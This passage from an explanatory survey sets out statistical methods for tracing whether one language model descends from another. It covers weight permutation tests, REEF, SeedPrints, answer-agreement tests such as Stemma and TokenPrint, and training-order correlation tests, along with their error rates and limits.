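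The second test also found every related pair, and it still worked after a more aggressive alteration. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, replaced one block of hidden units with a new random block, and trained the new block to reproduce the old one's outputs. They did this for each of the 32 blocks in turn. The weakest result was about 10⁻²⁶, for a block that had learned to copy the original poorly, and the others were all below 10⁻¹⁷³. Apparently, a block that learns to copy another block's outputs closely can develop similar units from a random start. This is an exception to the rule that independent starts don't match, but it required direct access to the original block's outputs, not just the model's answers.

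The same method extends the test to models without gate and up values, such as OpenAI's GPT-2. For each model, the investigator trains a substitute block that has these values to imitate the original block, then compares the substitutes. The results were below 10⁻⁶⁰ for related pairs and 0.36, 0.48 and 0.77 for the three unrelated pairs.

Because the second test can compare any block in one model with any block in another, it can also show which parts a developer reused. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The test matched all 28 layers of the 3B model to layers of the original, in the same order. Meta had apparently removed every sixth layer from layer 11 onwards (11, 17, 23 and 29). The test also matched 13 of the 1B model's 16 layers. Pruning had also reduced each block in the 3B model from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192.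 In the first block, the remaining units came from throughout the original list.

Some models inherit only part of their weights from another model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, is a hybrid that reuses some layers of Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues compared its weight matrices with Mistral's one by one, using the first test's matching method. In the first layer, one attention matrix gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while the gate and up weights gave 0.52 and 0.72, a difference that a single score for the whole model would have hidden.

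### HuRef and REEF

Two earlier methods take other approaches to rearranged weights. HuRef, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), combines weight matrices into products that stay the same under certain rearrangements. It also turns the result into an image, so that people can compare models by eye. One of its products uses the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which determine how much attention each position pays to the others. If a copier reorders their rows with a permutation matrix $P$, the product becomes

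$$(PW_Q)^{\top}(PW_K) = W_Q^{\top}P^{\top}PW_K = W_Q^{\top}W_K,$$

because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix. The reordering cancels out.

Other alterations don't cancel out in HuRef's scores. Zhu and colleagues rotated the model's internal coordinates and changed the scaling factors in its normalisation layers, then adjusted the remaining weights to keep the outputs the same. HuRef's three scores for Vicuna and Llama 2 fell from between 0.98 and 1 to between 0.09 and 0.16, compared with −0.01 to 0.13 for unrelated models. The first permutation-based test also failed on the altered model, but the second still gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

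Even on unaltered models, HuRef is better at identifying a model's family than the specific model. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that HuRef and three similar measures gave scores close to 1 for all the fine-tuned versions of one base model, which made those versions almost impossible to tell apart.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also multiply matrices, in this case a block's incoming and outgoing weights. They found that training gives these products a common component even in unrelated models, so they subtract it before comparing. In tests on small models, their score ranked every descendant above every unrelated model, and student models trained on another model's outputs scored near zero. The score also separated three known descendants of Llama 2 from seven unrelated public models. Reordering or rescaling hidden units can't change the score, but this guarantee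 does not cover the rotation that defeated HuRef. The two models must also have the same width and number of layers.

*REEF* (2024) compares activations instead of weights. The investigator gives both models the same questions, usually 200, and records the activations at one layer. For each model, a 200-by-200 table $K$ then shows how similar its activations are for every pair of questions. The score, called centred kernel alignment, measures how well the two tables agree:

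$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\langle K_c, L_c\rangle}{\lVert K_c\rVert\,\lVert L_c\rVert}.$$

Here $K_c$ and $L_c$ are the two models' tables after subtracting the averages, and the formula is the cosine similarity between them. The tables are the same size even if the models have different widths, and reordering or rotating the activations doesn't change them. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) explains that the method was meant to withstand fine-tuning, pruning and merging better than methods that compare weights.

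Unrelated models often come to treat the same questions as similar, which weakens this approach. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) applied REEF to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven model families. The scores of related and unrelated pairs overlapped, even after a correction for bias in the measure. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used REEF to rank possible parents for 22 models, the true parent came first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. REEF is therefore useful for shortlisting possible parents, but a high score alone is weak evidence of descent.

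### Marks present before training

Recent work has found that a model's random starting weights also affect how it responds to inputs, and that a faint trace of this effect survives training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed sequences of random tokens to untrained models and recorded which token each model predicted next. A few tokens came up far more often than they would if predictions were spread evenly over the vocabulary, and which tokens these were depended on the random seed. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, the most common prediction was token 23,062 with one seed and token 20,694 with another. Token 20,694 was predicted for about 10% of the longest sequences.

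The cause is a lopsided step in the hidden units. A simple version of this step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Before it, the values that two unrelated inputs produce average out to zero. Afterwards none are negative, so the two sets of outputs have something in common. If $z$ is a standard normal variable, the average of $\max(0,z)$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average of its square is $1/2$. The expected cosine similarity between the outputs for two unrelated inputs is therefore

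$$\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32.$$

In this simplified setting, a second block of hidden units raises the similarity to about 0.49. Attention has a larger effect. In an untrained model, it roughly averages over the preceding tokens, which cancels out their differences and keeps what they share. An attention layer after the first block raises the similarity to $T/(T+\pi-1)$ for a sequence of $T$ tokens, or 0.98 for 128 tokens. The model therefore maps every input to nearly the same direction, which depends only on the random weights. The token closest to that direction was the one the model favoured most in 76 of 100 random starts.

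The bias is much weaker in some architectures. A small Llama-style model predicted its favourite token for fewer than 1 in 1,000 sequences.

Training overwrites most of this pattern. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how much models overlap in which inputs they represent as close neighbours. The overlap was 0.4 to 0.8 between two untrained language models from the same family with different seeds, but only 0.2 to 0.4 between trained and untrained models. By this broad measure, training changes a model more than a new seed does, so any lasting mark of the seed must be in finer details.

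*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for those details. It feeds the same random inputs to two models and picks out the output dimensions in which both have unusually extreme averages. For each of these dimensions, it ranks the inputs by the size of the output in each model and calculates how well the two rankings agree. It then checks whether the agreement is higher than it would be between two tables of random numbers.

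The correlation between an untrained model and its trained descendant was only about 0.006, which means that the two models put roughly 50.3% of input pairs in the same order. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone makes a single correlation vary by about 0.007, so one dimension would not be enough to detect a correlation of 0.006. Averaging over 50 independent dimensions reduces the chance variation to about 0.001, which makes it detectable.

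Tong and colleagues trained four small models with different seeds on about 10 billion tokens each, using the same text in the same order. They applied the test to the models' final hidden activations, and it linked each model to its own random start, with p-values from about 10⁻⁹ to 0.003. When they compared models with the wrong starts, every p-value was above their threshold of 0.01.

Tong and colleagues then trained one of the models further on program code, along with a model from a different seed as a control. SeedPrints identified the true descendant, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁹ against 0.83 for the control. REEF wrongly scored the control higher than the descendant, at 0.58 against 0.56. HuRef's product-based score was 0.12 for the descendant and 0.03 for the control. Tong and colleagues count this as a failure because both scores are below the usual threshold of 0.8, but the descendant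 did score higher, and a threshold based on control models might have identified it.

Li and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with models that other developers had made from it.

| Descendant of Llama 2-7B | Further training (tokens) | SeedPrints p-value | HuRef score (products) | REEF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 10⁻⁹⁶ | 0.995 | 0.999 |
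| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 0.0005 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.002 | 0.337 | 0.995 |

SeedPrints detected all five, but the last two only by a modest margin. Among a thousand unrelated models, about two would produce a result as strong as Code Llama's by chance. Zhu and colleagues' test gave Code Llama a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Li and colleagues did not include that test in their comparison, but it looks like a much stronger choice for someone who has both sets of weights. SeedPrints also depends on the dimensions being in the same order in both models, so someone who copied a model could probably defeat the test by reordering them.

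The theory behind these marks explains why an untrained model has the bias, but not why some of it survives training or how much should remain after a given number of tokens. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion weights, and it is not known whether the mark is still detectable in much larger ones.

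## Can descent be shown from a model's answers alone?

The startup in the opening case might offer its model only as an online service, without publishing the weights. Outsiders then could not run the permutation test, but they could send the same prompts to the service and to the suspected ancestor and compare the answers. Close agreement is good evidence that two models are related in some way, but weaker evidence of descent, because models trained separately on similar text can also give similar answers.

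### Agreement on the next word

Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged, so a descendant's answers should match its parent's more often than they match other models'. Nikolić and colleagues test for this with unfinished sentences of 5 to 20 words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and compare only the first token that each model adds. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. If a model's tokens are sampled at random, the investigator can repeat a prompt and use the most frequent first token.

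The control models, which show how much agreement to expect without descent, do similar jobs to the candidate parent but are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is no closer to the candidate than to this control. A z-test divides the difference between the two rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

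$$z = \frac{0.60-0.45}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.525 \times 0.475 / 1000}} \approx 6.7,$$

where 0.525 is the average of the two rates. The p-value is about 10⁻¹¹.

The candidate must beat every control in this way. Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so the test applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. In the example, even the largest p-value, which comes from the closest control, is far below the strictest threshold, so the test reports descent.

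Now suppose the closest control agrees with the suspect on 57% of prompts. With 1,000 prompts the p-value is about 0.09, and the test does not report descent. With 3,000 prompts and the same rates it is about 0.009, and the test reports descent if the other controls are further behind. The extra prompts only make it more certain that the suspect is slightly closer to the candidate than to the controls, which can be true even if the suspect and candidate share no ancestry. Nikolić and colleagues found that adding prompts uncovered more true links but also increased the share of reported links that were wrong.

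The test was run on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had 100 fine-tuned models made from 10 popular parents with 1 to 4 billion weights. The other had 531 smaller models, of which 383 had a known parent. The test had to pick each model's parent from all the pretrained models in the collection. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the links it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true links (its recall). With 1,000 prompts, precision on the smaller models was 94%, but recall was only 68%.

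Precision was close to 100% when the investigator named one suspected parent in advance, but the wrong parents were mostly chosen at random. In a real dispute, the accuser would probably suspect a parent because the two models already seemed alike, which makes a false match more likely.

Precision depends heavily on which models serve as controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included specialised medical and coding models. If the controls are all general-purpose models, two unrelated coding models will look related.

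Choosing prompts carefully can reduce the number of queries needed. When Nikolić and colleagues drew 64 prompts at a time and kept the one that best separated the known models, 500 prompts chosen this way worked about as well as 3,000 random ones. However, the chosen prompts are no longer independent, so the p-values are no longer exact.

### Shared mistakes

This test requires the suspect model to continue a sentence. A chat service usually wraps each message in a template that marks it as coming from a user, so the model may reply to an unfinished sentence instead of completing it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) measured this effect on 770 pairs of models, using only the agreement rate, without controls. It reported the AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.988 when every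 model received bare sentences, but 0.556 when the chat models received them in chat templates.

The paper's own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions, so the exact wording of a reply matters less. Each model divides the possible questions into "decision regions" according to the option it picks, and a descendant should inherit much of this division. Most questions are little help, because any capable model answers them correctly. Stemma therefore starts with 3,000 exam questions and keeps 40 that the ancestor gets wrong. The ancestor must pick the same wrong option in most orderings, and an unrelated model must seldom pick it. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars work out which copy came from which by comparing the variants that the copies share.

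The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as its ancestor on 39 of the 40 questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched Qwen2.5-7B on 10. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version matched it on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

The 770 pairs came from 56 models in seven families. Each family had a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and several fine-tuned, merged or quantised versions. Six also had a distilled version, which started from the family's weights and was then trained on another model's outputs. Stemma's AUC was 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of related ones. In a separate test with different system prompts, role-play instructions, retrieved documents and sampling settings, it found 93.5% of related pairs.

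Zhang and colleagues don't give separate results for each kind of alteration, so the high average could hide a failure on one kind. Stemma missed 12 of the 98 related pairs. Those 98 include 14 pairs with merged models and 12 with distilled models, so Stemma could have missed all but two of the merged pairs, or all of the distilled ones. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test Stemma against someone who retrains a model on the public exam questions to change its answers.

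### Random answers and misspelt prompts

A service's temperature setting controls how randomly its model picks words. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DISTDNA* that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers about as much as switching to another model in the same family.

Their method, DistDNA, asks each of 20 prompts four times. A separate program turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method compares the two models' collections of vectors prompt by prompt. Repeating the prompts reduces the noise. If $d$ is the true distance between two models' answers and $\hat d$ is the measured one, then on average

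$$\hat d^{\,2} = d^2 + \frac{V_1}{R_1} + \frac{V_2}{R_2},$$

where $V$ is how much a model's answers to one prompt vary and $R$ is the number of answers per prompt. With a single answer to each prompt, even two samples from the same model can look far apart. Four answers cut the excess to a quarter.

DistDNA named the right model out of 115 known ones 81.3% of the time, or 89.9% with a trained classifier, across 36 combinations of sampling settings. But identifying an exact model is different from detecting descent. The 115 include base and instruction-tuned models, and naming the parent instead of the child counts as a mistake. When Hu and colleagues set a threshold to accept 95% of known models, DistDNA also wrongly matched 83.5% of models outside its list, and a trained filter only reduced this to 52.2%. DistDNA is therefore better suited to checking whether a service runs the model it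 advertises.

SetPrint measures how a model's answers change when its prompts do. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, took four programming prompts and made four misspelt versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. They collected ten answers to every version and averaged their vectors. For misspelling $i$, let $r_i$ be the direction in which the average answer moves. The score for an ancestor $S$ and a suspect $T$ is

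$$\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i^S - \bar r^S)\cdot(r_i^T - \bar r^T),$$

where $K$ is 16 and $\bar r$ is a model's average change. Subtracting the average removes whatever all the misspellings have in common. The score is high if the same misspelling moves both models' answers in similar directions.

Han and colleagues tested SetPrint on 13 source models and 149 suspects, including fine-tuned and quantised versions. SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776 and found 40.3% of related models at a 1% false positive rate. When they shuffled the changes so that the misspellings no longer corresponded, the AUC fell to 0.494, so the signal comes from the matching. REEF, which needs the models' activations, had an AUC of 0.896 on the same benchmark.

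### Lists of likely words

If a service reports the model's most likely next tokens, each prompt yields more evidence. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two models by listing each one's 20 most likely next tokens for each of 250 prompts. For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens the two lists share by the number of different tokens in both lists combined. Two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The main results use a layer near the end of the network, which requires access to the weights, but the final output worked slightly better, and five tokens per prompt were nearly enough.

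Wu and colleagues tried to identify the parents of five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The true parent was among the top two of 33 candidates every time but came first only once. In two cases, the parent's instruction-tuned version ranked above it. The method can therefore produce a shortlist of likely parents but can't reliably identify the right one.

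Compression lowered the scores only a little. A model stored with 8 bits per weight scored 0.92 against the original, and two models stored with 4 bits scored 0.85 and 0.82. The highest score between two different models in the main collection was 0.81, for Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version.

### Why the error rates don't form a ranking

| Method | Test set | Main result | Altered models |
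|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | 100 fine-tuned models; 531 smaller models | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | Mainly fine-tuned |
| Stemma | 770 pairs from 56 models | AUC 0.967; finds 87.8% at 1% false positives | Fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled, with one pooled result |
| TokenPrint | 32 models; 5 searches for a parent | AUC 0.86 for family groups; parent in top two in all 5 searches | Scores of 0.92 at 8 bits and 0.82–0.85 at 4 bits |
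| DistDNA | 115 known models | Names the right one 81.3–89.9% of the time | Identifies exact models, not descent |
| SetPrint | 13 sources, 149 suspects | AUC 0.776; finds 40.3% at 1% false positives | Fine-tuned and quantised, with one pooled result |

Precision depends on how many of the tested models are descendants, so it can't be compared with an AUC. The AUCs also measure different things. TokenPrint's AUC measures how well it recognises members of the same family group. Wu and colleagues put the DeepSeek models in separate groups from their parents, so correctly matching one of these models to its parent would count against the method.

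The Stemma and SetPrint experiments both include ZeroPrint, the method from *Reading Between the Lines*. Its AUC was 0.72 on SetPrint's benchmark and 0.617 on Stemma's, so Stemma's much better result probably doesn't come from an easier set of models. But ZeroPrint's AUC on Stemma's pairs rose to 0.807 without chat templates. How investigators send their prompts can therefore matter as much as which method they use.

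### Shared ancestry or shared data?

The main objection to all these methods is that two models may agree because they were trained on similar text, even if neither descends from the other. In Nikolić and colleagues' data, GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI trained separately on the same text, agreed on 64% of prompts. Sailor-0.5B, a further-trained version of Qwen1.5-0.5B, agreed with its parent on 61%. A model trained on another's answers can also resemble it without inheriting any weights.

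TokenPrint gives the clearest measurements. Three Pythia models of different sizes, trained separately on identical data, had an average overlap score of 0.48. Three fine-tuned models and their parents averaged 0.39, and pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22. Some of this overlap comes from tokens that are common in answers to any prompt. After Wu and colleagues subtracted the overlap between answers to different prompts, the first two averages were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.33.

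The effect also appears between models from different developers. Cerebras-GPT comes from another company and has a different tokenizer, but it and Pythia were trained on the same collection of text. Its corrected score against Pythia was 0.35 at the final output, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no documented relationship.

But each of these averages rests on only three pairs, and all three fine-tuned models were DeepSeek's, which had been heavily trained further. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, which was only lightly altered, scored 0.76. Two models trained separately on the same data can therefore be more alike than a model and its heavily fine-tuned version, but the Pythia models were still much less alike than the Qwen pair.

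Shared data also doesn't make models identical. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained sets of three models on the same data and trained a classifier to tell which one had written a passage. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What differed between the three models | Passages attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion weights) | 55.6% |
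| Learning rate | 49.4% |
| Random seed (starting weights and data order) | 46.1% |
| Starting weights only | 39.9% |
| Order of the fine-tuning data, with the same parent | 40.3% |
| Parent model, with the same fine-tuning data and order | 40.8% |

These accuracies are for single passages, and an investigator can collect many. If the classifier is right on 46.1% of passages and its mistakes are split evenly between the other two models, its most common answer over 100 independent passages would be right about 98% of the time. But the differences shrank when Suzuki and colleagues continued training to a trillion tokens, and the classifier needed up to a million sample passages from each model.

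This only partly answers the objection. Telling two models apart doesn't show which of them is the parent of a third. For that, the parent's peculiarities have to survive in the child and stand out from those that fine-tuning adds. The last two rows of the table suggest that this may be difficult. Three children of the same parent, fine-tuned on the same data in different orders, were about as easy to tell apart as three children of different parents.

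Stemma provides better evidence that answers can separate descent from similar training. Three of its seven families are Qwen models with similar designs and training methods but separate ancestry. They give 96 unrelated pairs that should be hard to tell from related ones. A false positive rate of at most 1% allows no more than 6 errors among all 672 unrelated pairs, so Stemma must have correctly classified at least 90 of these 96 as unrelated. But if all 6 errors were among these 96, the false positive rate for such similar models would be about 6%, which is high for an accusation of copying.

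The ideal control would be a model trained on the candidate parent's data from a different random start, but outsiders can rarely get one. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues doesn't need this control because it uses the order in which the candidate parent saw its training data. A separately trained model would normally have seen the same data in a different order.

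## Can the order in which a model learned things be recovered?

The order can be recovered only in part. In experiments with small models, researchers have sorted groups of facts by when the model learned them. In larger models, they have detected traces of a training order they already knew. Those traces are far too weak to show when the model saw any single example, but over a million examples they can show that one model descends from another. Neither method reconstructs the unknown order of a large model's pretraining data.

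### Facts sorted by training stage

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model on data in a known order. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with made-up ones so that the model could not use what it had learned in pretraining to answer questions about them. They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about one group after another, with five epochs (passes through the data) per group.

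They then asked a new kind of question about every made-up name and recorded the activations at one layer. Averaging the activations within each group gave six points. Viewed from the right angle, these points lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training. If $c_1$ and $c_6$ are the averages for the first and last groups, and $a$ holds the activations for one name, then

$$s = a \cdot (c_6 - c_1)$$

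measures how far along the line that name falls. Names learned recently tend to score higher.

Activations for individual names vary widely around their group's average. To test whether they could still be used to tell when a name was learned, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. They trained it on 80% of the names in the first and last groups, and it classified about 90% of the remaining names correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially the early ones. When the model had learned all the groups mixed together from the start, the probe did no better than guessing, as expected.

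The model's greater confidence about recent names does not fully explain the trace. Probes still worked at most positions in the text after the researchers matched the groups on the size and spread of their activations, or on several measures of confidence. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in a larger Llama model.

Further training weakened the trace without removing it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six groups mixed together, which did not require it to distinguish the groups. A new probe could still tell names in the first group from names in the last with 63% accuracy. That is too low to classify a single name reliably, but if an investigator knew that 100 names belonged to the same group, and the probe's errors were independent, a majority vote would classify the group correctly more than 99% of the time.

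### What the line measures

A name's position on the line mostly reflects when the model was last trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the six groups, as a seventh stage, that group's average moved to the recent end. Someone who relied on the line would therefore miss the group's first exposure. The extra stage sometimes shifted the other groups' positions too. After a second round on group two, for example, some of the groups in between appeared in reverse order.

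The amount of training also matters, since training on one group for 15 epochs instead of five moved its average further towards the recent end. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference would make two stages appear in the wrong order, although they didn't test this. If so, heavy training on a group long ago could look the same as light training on it recently, an example of equifinality. Recency and amount of training don't fully explain the order, though. The averages kept their original order even after the 30 mixed epochs, which covered every group equally often and equally recently.

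The same method might also recover the order of pretraining, since the lines from four separate fine-tuning runs were roughly parallel, and the direction from group five to group six was enough to put the four earlier groups in the right order. An investigator might therefore fine-tune a copy of a model on two new sets of facts, find the direction between them, and use it to sort what the model had learned before. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest this but leave it untested. It may be much harder for pretraining than for fine-tuning, because developers usually shuffle pretraining data, which scatters the facts about any one person across the whole run.

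Individual training examples leave a much weaker trace than groups of related facts. In another experiment, every name appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe correctly identified which stage contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed the signal completely.

### Testing a model against a shuffled order

Kuditipudi and colleagues get around this weakness by pooling a very large number of examples. Their method relies on an effect they call palimpsestic memorization. All training examples influence the finished model, but later ones partly overwrite the influence of earlier ones, so the model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to text from late in training. Models derived from it inherit this pattern.

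The investigator measures the likelihood that the suspect model gives to each of the ancestor's training examples $x_i$, subtracts the likelihood from an unrelated reference model, and correlates the result with the example's position $t_i$ in the training run:

$$r = \rho\big(\log p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_i),\; t_i\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which Zhu and colleagues' weight test also uses. The test includes a reference model because some texts are easier to predict than others, and this variation would otherwise hide the effect of position in the training order. The table shows how much the reference model helps. In each case, the suspect was Pythia-6.9B-deduped, and the test compared it with its own training order using 20 million tokens.

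| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.001 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The best reference was a model of the same size that had learned from nearly the same text in a different order.

The shuffle makes the p-value exact for the same reason as in the permutation test on weights. If the suspect is unrelated to the ancestor's training run, the correlation for the real order is equally likely to rank anywhere among those for reshuffled orders. This holds whatever the data contains, even if the suspect was trained on the same texts in an independently chosen order.

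Kuditipudi and colleagues use Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B-deduped, which come from separate training runs on similar data, to show the advantage of testing for training order over comparing models' answers. The two models agreed on 80% of prompts, while Pythia-1.4B and one of its own fine-tuned versions agreed on only 77%. Nikolić and colleagues' method, run with one of their own sets of control models, would report a link between the two separately trained models with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The order test compared each model with the other's training order and gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.96, neither statistically significant.

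### How a faint trace becomes strong evidence

The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.01, if the investigator picks two training examples at random, the later one has the higher adjusted likelihood only about 503 times in 1,000. For small correlations and many examples, the test statistic is approximately

$$t \approx r\sqrt{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. A correlation of 0.01 over one million examples gives $t = 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$, and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. If further training cuts the correlation to 0.001, the same million examples give $t = 1$, which is unremarkable. But 100 million examples bring $t$ back to 10.

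A fading trace therefore takes more queries to detect well before it is lost. The number of available examples ultimately limits how faint a trace can be detected. A pretraining run of 4 trillion tokens contains about a billion examples of 4,096 tokens each. Testing all of them would be enormously expensive, but it would give $t = 10$ even for a correlation of about 0.0003.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from Pythia and from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family. For 25 of the 29 Pythia descendants, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower with at least one of the training orders they tried. For all 12 OLMo descendants, it was below 10⁻⁴, and for nine of them it was below 10⁻¹³. Six base models trained on neither Pythia order all had p-values above 0.1.

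The four exceptions among the Pythia descendants were all small, with 1.4 billion weights. In three of them, fine-tuning had hidden the trace, probably unintentionally, and p-values were above 10⁻⁵. These three had also become much worse at predicting the original pretraining text, with average losses between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models.

The trace can survive a lot of further ordinary pretraining. Developers often go through their data more than once and reshuffle it each time, so an investigator can test for each epoch's order separately. The order of OLMo's first epoch was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens of training, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ in a test using 64 million tokens of queries. For OLMo-1.7, it was detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴ using 256 million. If these queries used sequences of 64 tokens,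 as the main experiments did, the correlations were at least about 0.006 and 0.002, respectively. In a toy model trained for ten epochs, the orders of the last four or five were generally detectable.

The test doesn't require access to the suspect model's probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues gave OLMo-7B the first 16 tokens of training examples and recorded whether the next token it produced matched the one in the example. With a single reply for each of 3 million examples, they obtained a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. They estimate that a typical test of a commercial service would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

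The larger obstacle is getting the ancestor's training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order for one part of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check a claim.

A model can also match a training order without being descended from another model trained in that order. The Pythia models of different sizes share a training order, and each matches it, although none started from another's weights. If a developer publishes a training order and someone else uses it to train a new model, the new model will match too.

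### A label that the training order contradicted

The test also revealed an apparent error in a widely used research model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained one set of Pythia models on the Pile, a large public text collection, and another on a copy with repeated documents removed. The Hugging Face page for EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023) lists the copy without repeats as the training data.

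The model's likelihoods suggest that it was trained on the standard Pile instead. Kuditipudi and colleagues found no sign of the deduplicated order (p = 0.91), but a very strong match to the standard Pile's order (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰). An earlier release of the same model, v0, showed the reverse, with p = 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ for the deduplicated order and p = 0.73 for the standard one, so the mistake seems to affect only the later release. The test can't show how the mistake happened. Someone may have uploaded the standard model under the wrong name or rerun the training with the wrong data, and either would leave the same match.

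Researchers use the Pythia models to study how training data affects a model. But anyone who compared the two later 2.8B releases to measure the effect of removing repeated documents was probably comparing two models trained on the same data.

### Why later examples have only a small advantage

Controlled experiments support the idea that models forget earlier examples. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chosen passages at different points in training. Memorization rose while the passages appeared and fell once they stopped. Models that saw the passages only early in training did worse on the final memorization tests than models that saw them late.

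Models may also get better at memorizing as training goes on. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), a 12-layer model needed fewer presentations to memorize rarer sequences, which tend to appear later in training. The number of presentations needed fell roughly as $k^{-0.7}$, where $k$ is a sequence's rank from most to least common, so a sequence ten times further down the ranking needed about a fifth as many.

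The learning rate can work in the opposite direction. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the mid-training of a small OLMo 2 model, inserting thousands of documents at known points. They compared this run with the original, which used the same data apart from the replaced passages. They measured, in log-likelihood per token, how much more likely each inserted document became than a similar document they had left out.

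| When the document appeared | Effect soon afterwards | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Early documents had a large initial effect because the learning rate was still high, but most of it faded. The initial effect of late documents was small and had little time to fade. These differences almost cancelled out, so across the whole stage the final effect was only slightly larger for later documents.

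Banaei and colleagues could see that the model had forgotten things because they had checkpoints from throughout the run. Someone with only the finished model might conclude that it had forgotten nothing. The researchers studied one model during one stage of training, in which the learning rate fell steadily to zero, and they warn that a different schedule would not produce the same balance.

### When only text is available

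The trace is much harder to use if the investigator can't query the suspect model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of detecting the trace from text alone.

The method that needs less computation looks for phrases of up to eight tokens that the text shares with each batch of training data, and checks whether later batches share more of them. For text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million, which is around ten novels. After 10% more training, the median was 0.044 even with 19 million tokens. The method might help a developer estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from its model, but it could not identify an individual account that uses the model.

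The other method is to retrain the last part of the ancestor's run on reshuffled data, then check whether the text is more likely under the original model than under the reshuffled copies. Kuditipudi and colleagues simulated this with three versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. Its developers had made them by running roughly the last 1% of pretraining with three different shuffles. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. In small test models, the method lost its statistical power once the suspect was fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training run used, even with 32,000 tokens of text.

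### Dating a model by what it knows

A model's knowledge of events shows how recent its training text was, but not when in training the model saw it, because training on shuffled data can present an article from 2023 before one from 2016. Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends, but *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found no public cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2.

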